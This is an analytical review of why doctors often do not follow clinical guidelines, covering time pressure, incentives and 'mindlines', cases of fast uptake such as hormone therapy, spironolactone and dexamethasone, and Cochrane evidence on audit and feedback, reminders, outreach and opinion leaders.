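Suppose the doctor without a team works ten hours a day. After seeing acutely ill patients and keeping records, which she has to do, she has 4.6 hours left for 21.3 hours of preventive and chronic care. She could provide just over a fifth of that care even if she knew and agreed with every guideline. An older estimate, cited in *Estimated time spent on preventive services by primary care physicians*, put preventive care alone at 7.4 hours a day. American family doctors spent about 1.3 hours a day on preventive visits in 2003, according to *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*, though they also fit some prevention into other visits.

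These calculations cover all guidelines together, so they can't explain why a doctor ignores a particular one. A referral for an eye examination takes a few minutes, and any doctor could find that time by giving up something else. *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* describes doctors as making these choices based on their personal impressions of each service's benefits and harms. The same article cites a finding that only 8% of American adults get all the preventive services recommended for them, partly because patients don't follow the advice.

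The shortage of time also casts some doubt on the gains reported in trials of guidelines. If a mailing leads doctors to spend more time on eye screening, they may spend less on vaccination or advice about smoking, and a trial that measures only eye examinations would miss that loss.

### Payment and fear of being sued

The case for financial and legal disincentives in Ontario rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Obstetricians knew the guideline and agreed with it, and Pierre and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals lacked the facilities for a trial of labour or had unduly restrictive policies. The remaining explanations they suggested included income, convenience, fear of litigation and what patients wanted.

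Pierre and colleagues did not measure the effects of convenience or fear of lawsuits, but both could plausibly lead an obstetrician to operate. She can schedule a planned caesarean for the morning, while a trial of labour may keep her at the hospital all night and end in a caesarean anyway. If a baby is harmed during labour, she may have to explain in court why she did not operate, whereas a mother is less likely to sue over an unnecessary operation that went well. Pierre and colleagues also suggested that obstetricians may have thought their own patients were more complicated than the hypothetical ones. The Ontario research concluded that guidelines were unlikely to change practice quickly without new incentives or the removal of disincentives. Given this evidence, that was a reasonable guess.

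Removing financial obstacles is not enough, since the later Ontario mailings failed even though cost was not a barrier. There is better evidence that extra money can help. Patel-Syed and colleagues describe a trial in opioid treatment programmes, where staff could earn $50 for each month in which they met a skills target and $200 for each patient who met an attendance target. Staff in this group had roughly two to four times the odds of adopting the recommended therapy, but they also got extra coaching, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the payments. Even if payment speeds up adoption, it doesn't follow that doctors were failing to follow guidelines because they weren't paid to.

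### Mindlines

The explanations so far mostly treat the doctor as someone who decides alone. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, Gabbay and le May spent two years observing and interviewing staff in English general practice to see how they reached decisions. They built their account from one practice, with nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist, and checked it in a second. They chose highly regarded practices, so poor doctoring can't explain what they saw.

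The staff Gabbay and le May studied rarely consulted guidelines or research. They relied on what the researchers called mindlines, unwritten guidelines that clinicians carry in their heads and reinforce in one another. Clinicians build them from their training and experience, brief reading, and conversations with colleagues, respected specialists, patients and drug company representatives. A published guideline can still influence a mindline, but usually because someone mentions it in informal conversation.

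*10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015), a review of research on the idea, describes a study in Tanzania in which clinicians diagnosed malaria too often, contrary to the national guidelines on fever. Their mindlines seemed to include three shared beliefs: malaria was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, it was a more acceptable diagnosis, and missing a case was indefensible. They had already picked up these beliefs in training. Another study in the review found that family doctors prescribed from a personal list of drugs, which they updated through experience and colleagues and seldom by looking anything up. If Ontario doctors did the same, a postcard about thiazides had to change a list that their colleagues had helped to shape.

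The idea of mindlines is popular, but it has less research behind it than the citations suggest. Wieringa and Greenhalgh found 340 publications that used the term or cited the original article, and classed 133 of them as mentioning mindlines without explaining or developing the idea. Many of the rest took the term to mean only that doctors ask colleagues for advice. Observing a few practices also can't show how much adherence would improve if the mindlines changed.

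People also disagree about whether mindlines are a problem. Some guideline developers consider them outdated, and one critic feared they could supply "counterfeit evidence". Wieringa and Greenhalgh argue that much clinical knowledge can't be written down as rules, and that doctors need mindlines to apply general findings to individual patients. *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are 'Conditional'* similarly notes that guideline panels usually consider one well-defined option at a time, while a doctor has to weigh everything about the patient at once. Both sides have a point. The Tanzanian clinicians' mindlines led to bad care, but a doctor who followed every guideline separately for a patient with five diseases could also do harm.

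### What could a better document change?

The most direct test is the thiazide trial, where Zwarenstein and colleagues found that the psychologists' card did no better than the plain one. But the test was narrow, because both cards told doctors that thiazides work well, which most already believed. When Presseau and colleagues asked doctors why an elderly patient might not get a thiazide, about three-quarters mentioned clinical features such as other illnesses or allergies, and about 60% mentioned side effects. Neither card's bullet points addressed these concerns. A card that explained which patients should have a different drug, and how to handle side effects, might have done better.

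Clearer writing is most likely to help where doctors misremember the advice, as the obstetricians did. It might also reduce clinical inertia. Advice to "consider stepping up treatment" leaves a doctor free to wait indefinitely, but if a guideline recommends a second drug after two high readings, she will at least know when she is departing from it, though she may still have good reason to.

Guideline panels can also save doctors time by ranking their recommendations by how much they help patients and dropping the weakest. They could estimate how many minutes each recommendation takes, as Porter and colleagues did for whole sets of guidelines. But a panel that only adds recommendations makes the shortage of time worse, even if the recommendations are well written.

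Habits are harder for a guideline to change because a doctor reads it at one time and sees the patient at another, when the cues for her old habits are all present. Guideline writers could encourage her to plan when and how she will act. In *Planning to be routine*, clinicians who made such plans were more likely to report giving recommended diabetes care, apparently because planning helped them form habits, though this evidence is also self-reported. Better wording can't change what an insurer pays for a trial of labour, or add an ophthalmologist to a region that has none.

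Researchers agree less about mindlines. A paper from the Canadian Thoracic Society proposed that guidelines contain points that are easy to understand and pass on, so that the points could spread between colleagues as mindlines do. Wieringa and Greenhalgh call this naive, because it treats knowledge as a set of facts to transmit. The proposal still seems worth trying, since doctors can hardly pass on advice they can't remember. They would also need a trusted colleague to raise the advice. Researchers in Ontario tried this with the caesarean guideline by recruiting respected local obstetricians to promote it.

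## When has publication alone changed practice quickly?

The caesarean guideline and the Ontario mailings barely changed practice, but doctors have sometimes changed what they prescribe within months of a new result. The best-known examples are hormone therapy for menopausal women after 2002, the heart drugs ramipril and spironolactone around 2000, and a steroid for COVID-19 in 2020. In most of these cases, publication came with something else, such as heavy news coverage, visits from drug company representatives or a government alert. Spironolactone is the closest to a case of publication alone, and its rapid spread in Ontario seems to have killed some patients.

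### Hormone therapy after 2002

In the 1990s, American doctors prescribed hormones to more and more women after menopause because many believed the drugs were good for women's health. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, estimated that prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women a year. In July 2002, researchers running the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, reported that oestrogen combined with progestin did more harm than good. They had stopped that part of the trial early, mainly because of extra cases of breast cancer.

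Hormone therapy prescriptions fell month after month. In the first half of 2003, American pharmacies filled 66% fewer prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, than in the first half of 2002. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell by 33%, even though the trial of oestrogen alone was still running. The decline also lasted, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that the share of postmenopausal American women using hormone therapy fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% in 2020.

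These falls are much larger than any effect in the mailing trials, but publication was not the only cause. The result made headlines, and women could stop taking their pills without asking a doctor. Many did so at once, according to *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy*. Manufacturers also cut their spending on promotion by more than a third within nine months, perhaps because demand had fallen so sharply, but less advertising would have reduced sales further.

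Many women were already stopping hormone therapy before the trial's results were published. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites a prescription database in which 53% of users stopped in 2001 and 67% in 2002. With so many women stopping each year, total use would fall quickly once fewer women started, even if the news persuaded no current user to stop.

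An earlier trial of the same hormones changed practice much less. In 1998, researchers reported that the combination did not prevent heart attacks in women who already had heart disease. Over the next three years, use of combined therapy fell by 14% in Marin County, California, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. It fell by 57.3% in the four or five years after the 2002 result. Both results appeared in the same leading journal, so publication alone can't explain the difference. The later trial studied healthy women, found clear harm and attracted far more attention, but the Marin figures can't show which of these mattered most.

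Some doctors now think practice changed too much. Women in the 2002 trial were 63 on average, and most were more than ten years past menopause, so the balance of risks and benefits may be better for a 51-year-old woman with severe hot flushes. Many younger women stopped taking hormones, or never started, because of results from much older women.

### Spironolactone and dangerous potassium levels

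In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in September 1999, spironolactone, a cheap and long-established drug, cut deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30%. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, followed prescriptions and hospital admissions among more than 1.3 million older people in Ontario. Among patients who had recently been in hospital for heart failure and were taking an ACE inhibitor, another standard heart drug, the rate of spironolactone prescriptions was 34 per 1,000 in 1994. It rose immediately after RALES came out and reached 149 per 1,000 by late 2001.

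Both drugs can raise blood potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Hospital admissions for high potassium in the same group rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 patients, and deaths linked to it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimate that in 2001 there were 560 more of these admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital (95% confidence interval 27 to 120) than expected from earlier trends.

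They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, but a benefit would have been hard to detect. If the prescription rates mean that 11 or 12 more patients in every hundred took the drug, and it cut their risk of death by 30%, deaths in the whole group would have fallen by only 3% or 4%.

Part of the trouble was that doctors gave the drug to patients unlike those in the trial. Prescribing in the United States rose sevenfold, and *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites a finding that 31% of the patients treated there had kidney function or potassium levels that would have excluded them from RALES.

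In Tayside, Scotland, prescribing rose faster without the harm. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) reports that the spironolactone prescription rate among comparable patients rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. Potassium tests in patients on the drug doubled over the same period. Dangerously high potassium readings outside hospital fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients, even though more testing usually uncovers more cases.

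Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring for the difference from Ontario. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they studied one region of about 400,000 people, did not adjust for other risks, and had no figures on testing in Ontario. If they are right, following RALES properly meant both prescribing the drug and continuing to check the patient's blood, and Ontario's doctors took up the prescribing much more readily than the checking.

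Years after the rapid rise, many eligible patients still went without a drug like spironolactone. Wei and colleagues cite a study of American hospitals between 2005 and 2007 in which fewer than a third of eligible patients received one. Doctors in the United States had also given spironolactone to some patients who should not have had it.

### Did publication or promotion do the work?

Drug companies had little reason to promote spironolactone but good reason to promote ramipril, an ACE inhibitor. In the Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation (HOPE), a Canadian-led trial that came out about the same time as RALES, ramipril reduced deaths and cardiovascular events in people at high risk. In *Synergy between publication and promotion*, Majumdar, McAlister and Soumerai (2003) used the two trials to separate the effect of publication from that of marketing. They compared pharmacy sales in Canada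 and the United States before and after each trial, allowing for existing trends, and estimated how much companies spent on sales visits to doctors.

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on visits per doctor, year before HOPE | $18 | $13 |
| Spending on visits per doctor, year after HOPE | $27 | $23 |
| Growth in ramipril prescribing after HOPE | 12% a month | 5% a month |
| Ramipril's share of ACE inhibitors a year later | 30% | 6% |
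| Growth in spironolactone prescribing after RALES | 2% a month | 2% a month |

If these rates compounded for a year, ramipril prescribing would almost quadruple in Canada and rise by 80% in the United States, while spironolactone prescribing would rise by 27% in both countries. Majumdar and colleagues found a much smaller rise in spironolactone prescribing than the one among Ontario's heart failure patients, presumably because they counted everyone who took the drug, including people with other conditions. They conclude that publication changes practice modestly and that promotion speeds up adoption.

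Spironolactone use grew equally in both countries, so Canadian doctors probably don't adopt every new result faster than American ones. The difference in spending also looks too small to explain the difference in ramipril use. After the trial, companies spent only $4 more per doctor in Canada, and spending had grown faster in the United States, yet ramipril's market share was five times as high in Canada. Canadian doctors may have paid more attention to HOPE because Canadians ran it and many Canadian hospitals took part, which would have sped up adoption even without sales visits.

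Comparing ramipril with spironolactone within one country is even harder. A doctor can easily switch a patient from one ACE inhibitor to another, whereas spironolactone is an additional drug for a smaller and sicker group. The comparison therefore supports the view that promotion helps, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

Publication can't have caused all of the Canadian rise, because prescriptions began to climb before the paper was in print. Among older people in Ontario they rose by 400%, which the Canadian Medical Association Journal's *Ramipril use in Canada* (2003) called unprecedented. Yusuf and Dagenais, two of the HOPE investigators, defended the marketing by arguing that patients benefit when doctors hear about a treatment that is simple, safe and cost-effective. That argument is fair for ramipril, but companies promote the drugs that earn them money, and in this case they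 ignored one that had cut deaths by 30%.

### Dexamethasone in June 2020

At a press conference on 16 June 2020, researchers from RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen for COVID-19. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked the use of dexamethasone and similar steroids in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen received one of these steroids. They estimate that the share then jumped from 29% to 49% almost immediately, and that by January 2021 it was between 75% and 80%.

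A jump of 20 percentage points is five times Cochrane's median for printed materials, but doctors had much more than a publication to guide them. That same afternoon, according to AFP's *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020), the health secretary said the drug would become part of standard NHS treatment and that 200,000 courses were ready. The government's chief medical officer sent an alert asking clinicians to consider the drug for patients who needed oxygen. The Welsh health minister, Vaughan Gething, said an alert had gone to every NHS organisation and clinician in Wales, and that all the health boards there had already been recruiting patients for the trial.

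The crisis must have helped. Between a fifth and a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 were dying in June 2020, and doctors had no other treatment known to save lives. Dexamethasone was also a familiar drug, and a course cost £5, according to HuffPost UK's *Lifesaving Coronavirus Drug Approved For Immediate Use By NHS*.

British doctors first acted on preliminary results, which the researchers had announced before publishing a paper. Singapore's Ministry of Health reported in *Should dexamethasone be used for COVID-19?* (2020) that some experts there advised against widespread use of dexamethasone until the full data had passed peer review. The same news therefore led to different advice in two health systems.

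Whether uptake was quick depends on the standard. In October 2020, when a little over half of the patients on oxygen had received steroids, Närhi, Drake and colleagues told government advisers that adoption had been slow, in *Delayed adoption of corticosteroids as standard of care for hypoxic patients* (2020). In March 2022, many of the same researchers called it rapid, comparing it with the 17 years that new evidence is often said to take to reach practice. The earlier judgement is more useful for a treatment that could save a patient's life that week.

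### A slow case: tamoxifen

In June 2013, NICE recommended that women with a raised risk of breast cancer consider taking tamoxifen, an old cancer drug, to prevent it. Curtis, Walker and Goldacre (2018), in *Impact of NICE guidance on tamoxifen prescribing in England 2011–2017*, examined the prescriptions of almost every general practice in England. Tamoxifen prescribing, which had been flat, did not jump after the guideline but began to rise by about 0.33 extra daily doses per 1,000 women each month.

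With 13.8 million women in the relevant age group, that is roughly 4,550 extra daily doses a month, enough for 150 more women to take the drug every day. By December 2016 the rise had added up to about 6,440 women on tamoxifen, and Curtis and colleagues attribute another 2,010 on raloxifene to the guideline. Around 500,000 women were eligible, and in earlier studies about 10% of those offered the drugs had accepted. At that rate, 50,000 women might have taken one. The actual total of 8,450 was 17% of that number.

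Before the guideline came out, a specialist clinic in Manchester directly invited 1,279 eligible women to consider tamoxifen, and 136 of them (10.6%) chose to take it. Across England, 8,450 women amount to 1.7% of those eligible. The Manchester women were younger and already under regular screening, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many women elsewhere were never offered the drug.

Hopcroft (2018), in *Comment on 'Impact of NICE guidance on tamoxifen prescribing in England 2011-2017'*, objected that family doctors were being blamed unfairly. NICE had asked specialists, not family doctors, to discuss the drugs with women, and had told doctors in most cases not to seek out people with a family history. He has a good point about blame, but it doesn't show that uptake was faster than the data suggest. Family doctors usually take over prescriptions that specialists have started, so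 those prescriptions would appear in the same data.

Women also had good reasons to hesitate. *Prescribing tamoxifen in primary care for the prevention of breast cancer* notes that neither drug was licensed for prevention and that both raise the risk of blood clots. About one in every 42 women who take either drug avoids a breast cancer diagnosis in the first ten years. Some of the 90% who declined presumably understood the evidence well.

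### How much do the fast cases have in common?

Of the four fast cases, spironolactone is the only one where publication alone still seems to have changed practice. Even there, a trial rather than a guideline changed practice, and word had spread before the paper appeared because the researchers reported their results in late 1998. The letters in British Columbia are the other candidate, with the advantage of a control group.

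People usually explain fast uptake by features of the advice, but the likely features fit the slow cases almost as well. Närhi and colleagues, for example, credit the simplicity and familiarity of dexamethasone and its large benefit compared with its risks. Other likely features are that the advice concerns death or severe illness, helps doctors avoid doing harm, and needs no new equipment.

| Recommendation | Uptake | One simple act? | Severe outcome at stake? | Harm to avoid? |
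|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop combined hormone therapy | Fast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give dexamethasone for COVID-19 | Fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prescribe ramipril | Fast in Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add spironolactone | Fast | No, blood tests too | Yes | No |
| Stop using doxazosin | Slow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer tamoxifen for prevention | Slow | No | Yes | No |
| Start with a thiazide | No change | Yes | Little | No |

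Doxazosin, a blood-pressure drug, is the hardest case for the theory to explain. In 2000, researchers stopped part of a large trial early because doxazosin was riskier than a diuretic and no more effective. Its use declined only modestly, according to a summary of Hersh and colleagues' work on EmpowHER, a women's health website. The advice itself looks just like the advice on hormone therapy. The obvious difference is that millions of women heard about hormones on the news, while few patients on doxazosin can have known that the trial existed. None of the seven recommendations required new equipment, so they can't show whether that matters.

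The larger problem is that researchers mostly study these cases after noticing that practice changed quickly. Suppose experts publish 100 simple recommendations and 100 complicated ones, and ten of the simple ones and two of the complicated ones spread fast. Simplicity raised the chance of spreading fast from 2% to 10%, but an organisation that relied on it would still usually be disappointed. But someone who looks only at the twelve fast cases will find that ten were simple, and may conclude that simple advice spreads fast.

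Comparisons within a single case are less open to this problem, and the steroid data allow several. After the same announcement, 84.4% of patients with severe COVID-19 received a steroid, compared with 58.8% of those with mild illness, which suggests that severity affects how doctors respond. Doctors also had a medical reason to favour sicker patients, since the trial had found more benefit in patients who needed more breathing support. Clear advice seems to matter too. Guidance for pregnant women was limited and kept changing, and 54.2% of those with moderate or severe illness received a steroid, compared with 87.8% of other women of similar age. But only 70.3% of patients aged 80 or over with moderate or severe illness received one, although they were among the most likely to die.

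Researchers could test whether such features predict uptake by asking independent raters to score new recommendations before publication, then tracking all of them, including those that are later forgotten. For drugs, this would be fairly cheap in England, where Curtis and colleagues already run OpenPrescribing, a public website that shows each practice's prescriptions.

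## Which added measures change behaviour, and by how much?

Doctors follow guidelines somewhat more often when someone shows them their own results, reminds them, visits them, or gets a respected colleague to explain the advice. The median gain is between about 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the measure and the review. The lower end of that range is no better than the 4 points for printed materials, but the trials involved different tasks, doctors and comparison groups, so these figures can't establish whether the extra effort is worthwhile. Trials that compare two approaches directly are more informative, and their results are mixed.

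### Audit and feedback

Suppose a practice gets a report showing that 12 of its 30 patients with newly diagnosed diabetes had an eye examination, compared with 27 out of 30 at the top practices in the region. The doctors may have thought they referred almost everyone, like the Ontario doctors who were surprised by their own charts. They would not have learned otherwise by rereading the guideline.

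Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, describe feedback as a loop in which people compare their performance with a target, try to close the gap, and measure again. The loop works only if doctors care about the gap and believe the figures. According to Ivers and Foy, doctors often object that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate, or that they don't know how to do better. The first two objections are sometimes correct, because routine records often leave out things that make one doctor's patients harder to treat than another's.

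*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials, most often about prescribing or ordering tests. Its evidence goes only to June 2020. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group on yes-or-no outcomes, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6). The weighted mean was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

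The difference is partly due to the largest results, because a quarter of the gains were above 8.6 points and these pull up the mean. The two figures also weight trials differently. The median seems to count each of the 558 outcomes once, so a trial that measured twenty outcomes counts twenty times. For the mean, Ivers and colleagues adjusted for outcomes that came from the same trial and gave more weight to trials that provided more information after the correction for clustering.

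An invented example shows how much this can matter. Three trials test feedback. The first measures one outcome, which improves by 12 points, the second measures one that improves by 8, and the third measures seven that each improve by 1. The median improvement across the nine outcomes is 1 point, while the average across the three trials, weighting each equally, is 7.

A ministry that pays for hundreds of feedback programmes should care more about the mean, since a few large successes would raise the total improvement. The median and the range are a better guide to what will probably happen at a hospital planning one programme. About a quarter of the outcomes did not improve.

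Ivers and Foy write that the effects of feedback have grown slightly over the past decade, but the medians have fallen, from 7 points in Cochrane's 2003 edition to 4.3 in 2012 and 2.7 now. The new mean is higher than the 2012 median, but that difference may only reflect the change of statistic. The fall in the medians could also come from a change in method, such as later trials measuring more outcomes each.

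Some kinds of feedback went with larger gains than others. Feedback did better when it:

- covered the individual doctor's patients and not just the team's;
- compared the doctor with top performers or a benchmark (comparison with the average made no clear difference);
- involved a local champion whom the doctor already knew;
- included discussion and not only a written report or a lecture;
- came with help in using it and a plan of specific actions.

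Gains were also larger where adherence had been low. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they don't prove that adding a champion would improve a given programme. Hospitals that can find a champion may be better organised in other ways. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, although the feedback-loop theory predicts larger ones. Perhaps researchers plan several rounds when they expect a problem to be hard to change. The advice on comparing doctors with their peers has firmer support, because trials that randomised doctors to different kinds of feedback also favoured including this comparison over giving none.

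Ivers and Foy describe a trial in West Yorkshire in which 144 general practices took part in a programme based on quarterly feedback, along with visits and computer searches for the patients concerned. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. The programme had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on what the patient does.

Feedback may also help doctors give up tests and treatments that do little good. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled six trials and found an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00), with low certainty. If 30% of patients were getting an unnecessary test, this would lower the share to about 26%. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from 0.48 to 1.40, so a new programme could cut such care by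 a lot or increase it.

### Reminders

A reminder, such as a referral form that opens when a doctor enters a new diagnosis, reaches her while she is deciding. It helps if she would otherwise forget, and it prompts her to refer patients who see well and so give her no other cue. Oxman and colleagues cautioned that reminders would probably work only where doctors lacked the right information at the right time.

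*Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 235 studies published up to 1998 and found that reminders worked best, with a median gain of 14.1 percentage points across 14 comparisons from cluster randomised trials. Later evidence on computer systems that advise doctors as they work is less impressive. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 108 studies with 1.2 million patients and found that most systems brought small to moderate improvements. A minority did much better, but the researchers could not identify what made them different.

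Simple reminders can work. *‘It depends’* includes two reviews of paper reminders, which found slight to moderate gains. It also includes a review of efforts to reduce imaging for low back pain, in which a referral form with built-in guidance cut imaging in a hospital by 36.8% and targeted reminders to family doctors cut it by 22.5%. Doctors have to complete the referral form to get a scan, so they can't easily overlook the advice.

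Doctors overlook much computerised advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems*, found that clinicians used the systems only 34.2% of the time. That figure comes from the 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies that reported use. If a system raised adherence by 15 percentage points whenever doctors used it, and they used it for a third of eligible patients, overall adherence would rise by only 5 points. Use was higher where the developers had checked that the patient data were good enough and had dealt with other barriers to the change.

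### Visits and meetings

Educational outreach is modelled on drug company sales visits. A trained person, often a doctor or pharmacist, comes to the clinic, asks how the doctor usually treats a condition, explains a few recommendations and answers objections. If a doctor avoids thiazides because of side effects, the visitor can discuss how to manage those effects, a topic neither of the Ontario cards covered.

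Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* found a median gain of 5.6 points (interquartile range 3.0 to 9.0) in 28 trials, some of which combined visits with other measures. Gains in prescribing were fairly consistent (median 4.8 points, range 3.0 to 6.5), but gains in other kinds of care, such as screening, varied much more. The evidence goes only to March 2007, so it excludes some later failures.

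Educational meetings, such as lectures, seminars and workshops, reach more doctors per hour of the teacher's time. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers 215 trials. The median gain over no meeting was 4.0 points, with an interquartile range of 0.3 to 13.0. The mean was higher, at 6.8, as it was for feedback. Cochrane's confidence interval for the mean, 6.62 to 6.97, looks far too narrow, because a simple average of 65 results that varied this much would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

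Earlier reviews by Oxman and colleagues and by Bero and colleagues grouped lectures with printed materials as methods that did little or nothing, and many educators have since favoured interactive workshops. Cochrane found no good evidence for this preference. Trials of lectures tended to find larger gains than trials of interactive meetings, and the few trials that compared the two directly were too weak to show which works better. In Cochrane's feedback review, however, the pattern favoured interaction. Both patterns come from comparisons across trials, so I would not redesign a programme based on either.

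### Respected colleagues

After the consensus statement on caesareans failed to change practice in Ontario, researchers tested two added measures with 76 doctors in 16 community hospitals. Some doctors received feedback from audits of their charts. Others learned about the guideline from a local opinion leader, a colleague they trusted, and a control group got neither measure.

The researchers then examined the charts of all 3,552 women with a previous caesarean. After 24 months, the doctors who had received feedback did no better than the control group. Doctors taught by an opinion leader had a 46% higher rate of trials of labour than the control group and an 85% higher rate of vaginal births. Their patients also spent less time in hospital, and the researchers found no harm attributable to the change.

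These are relative increases. If 20% of women in the control group had a vaginal birth, an 85% increase would bring the rate to 37%, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the control rate were 10%, the gain would be half as large. Either gain would be far larger than what the original announcement achieved.

It is uncertain whether feedback failed, because the trial included only 16 hospitals, with an average of 222 women in each. If ρ, the correlation between patients in the same hospital, was 0.05, clustering reduced the effective sample size by a factor of about 12, so the 3,552 charts carried as much information as about 295 independent patients. With those patients split evenly between three groups and a vaginal birth rate of 20%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 11 points. Feedback could therefore have produced its usual gain of 3 to 6 points without the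 trial detecting it.

An opinion leader can plausibly influence doctors in two ways that a document can't. If the most respected obstetrician in a hospital starts to offer a trial of labour, her colleagues may feel less exposed to blame if they offer one and it goes badly. She can also change the shared habits that Gabbay and le May called mindlines. The Ontario trial did not test either explanation.

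Later trials suggest that Ontario's was one of the more successful. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, found a median gain of 10.8 points (interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6) across 18 trials. They rate the evidence as moderate certainty, and most of it comes from North America. In most trials, researchers identified the leaders by asking clinicians which colleagues they turned to for advice, but didn't describe clearly what the leaders then did. A hospital trying to repeat a success would therefore know how to choose opinion leaders but not what to ask them to do. None of the trials reported costs.

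### Tailoring measures to barriers

The approach that sounds most sensible is tailoring, which means finding out why doctors don't follow a recommendation and then choosing measures that address those reasons. For example, if nurses find a guideline too long for a short appointment, they might get a one-page summary or an electronic prompt.

The 2015 edition of Cochrane's review, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, pooled 15 trials and found an odds ratio of 1.56 (1.27 to 1.93), equivalent to adherence rising from 50% to 61%, or from 10% to 15%. The 2026 update, *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice*, includes 79 studies and concludes that tailoring probably improves practice slightly.

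One likely reason for the disappointing results of tailoring is that barriers are often poorly diagnosed, since doctors' answers about them barely predict what appears in their charts. In Cochrane's review of meetings, trials that included techniques for identifying barriers even tended to have smaller gains. Another reason is that researchers who identify different barriers often choose the same measures. The most common components of tailored programmes were educational materials, meetings and feedback, which most untailored programmes also use.

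### Payment and legal requirements

A payment scheme changes doctors' incentives directly by paying a practice for each target it meets, while feedback, reminders and visits leave those incentives unchanged. A law or an accreditation body can pressure a whole hospital to fix problems that an individual doctor can't, such as a staff shortage.

The effects of financial and regulatory measures are hard to express in percentage points, because governments often introduce them everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Grimshaw and colleagues had categories for both, but the single measures that researchers had commonly tested were reminders, educational materials and feedback. Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework pays family practices according to their yearly results, so the effect of payment is hard to separate from the effect of being measured. The American opioid programmes that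 paid staff for meeting targets also gave them extra coaching. Cochrane suggests that educational meetings may be more effective than some alternatives, including fees, but rates this evidence as low certainty.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, offers some evidence that accountability matters. In the mid-1990s it reorganised, began to measure quality closely and made clear who was responsible for the results. Within five years, according to Ivers and Foy, its patients were getting better care than a national sample on a broad range of measures. The gap was largest in the areas it actively monitored, which reorganisation alone does not obviously explain. But managers may have chosen to monitor the areas that were easiest to improve.

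A trial in 25 Chinese hospitals went beyond sending doctors reports and made feedback a form of supervision. At monthly administrative meetings, doctors reviewed one another's antibiotic prescriptions for children with colds and similar infections, and the top 10% of prescribers had to explain to colleagues and managers why they had not followed the guidelines. Over six months, the antibiotic prescribing rate fell from 82% to 40% in hospitals using this approach and from 75% to 70% in the others. After adjustment, the estimated effect was a 29-point reduction, more than ten times the median for feedback. The programme also trained the doctors and advised parents, so the effect can't be attributed to the meetings alone.

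Such pressure also gives doctors a reason to improve the figures without improving care. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, responded to feedback by gaming their results to appear to meet their targets. They add that feedback programmes seldom measure effects on care outside the targets. The temptation is presumably stronger if payment depends on the score.

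### Are the gains larger than a letter's?

For five kinds of measure, Cochrane has a median gain over a control group or another comparison.

| Measure | Median gain (points) | Interquartile range | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 4 | 1 to 9 | February 2019 |
| Audit and feedback | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | June 2020 |
| Educational meetings | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | November 2016 |
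| Educational outreach | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | March 2007 |
| Local opinion leaders | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | July 2018 |

On these figures, feedback does worse than a letter, and meetings do no better than one. Only opinion leaders do clearly better than the rest, and even their range overlaps with all the others. In 2004, Grimshaw and colleagues also found smaller gains from feedback and outreach than from educational materials. The median gain was 8.1 points for educational materials, 7.0 for feedback and 6.0 for packages that included outreach. The figures for materials and feedback came from only four and five cluster randomised comparisons, respectively.

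We can't conclude that letters work as well as feedback, partly because the room for improvement differs between trials. Suppose a programme always persuades doctors to treat a fifth of the patients they would otherwise have missed. Adherence would rise by 12 percentage points if it started at 40%, but by only 2 if it started at 90%. Two reviewers would therefore report very different effects for the same programme if their trials had different starting points.

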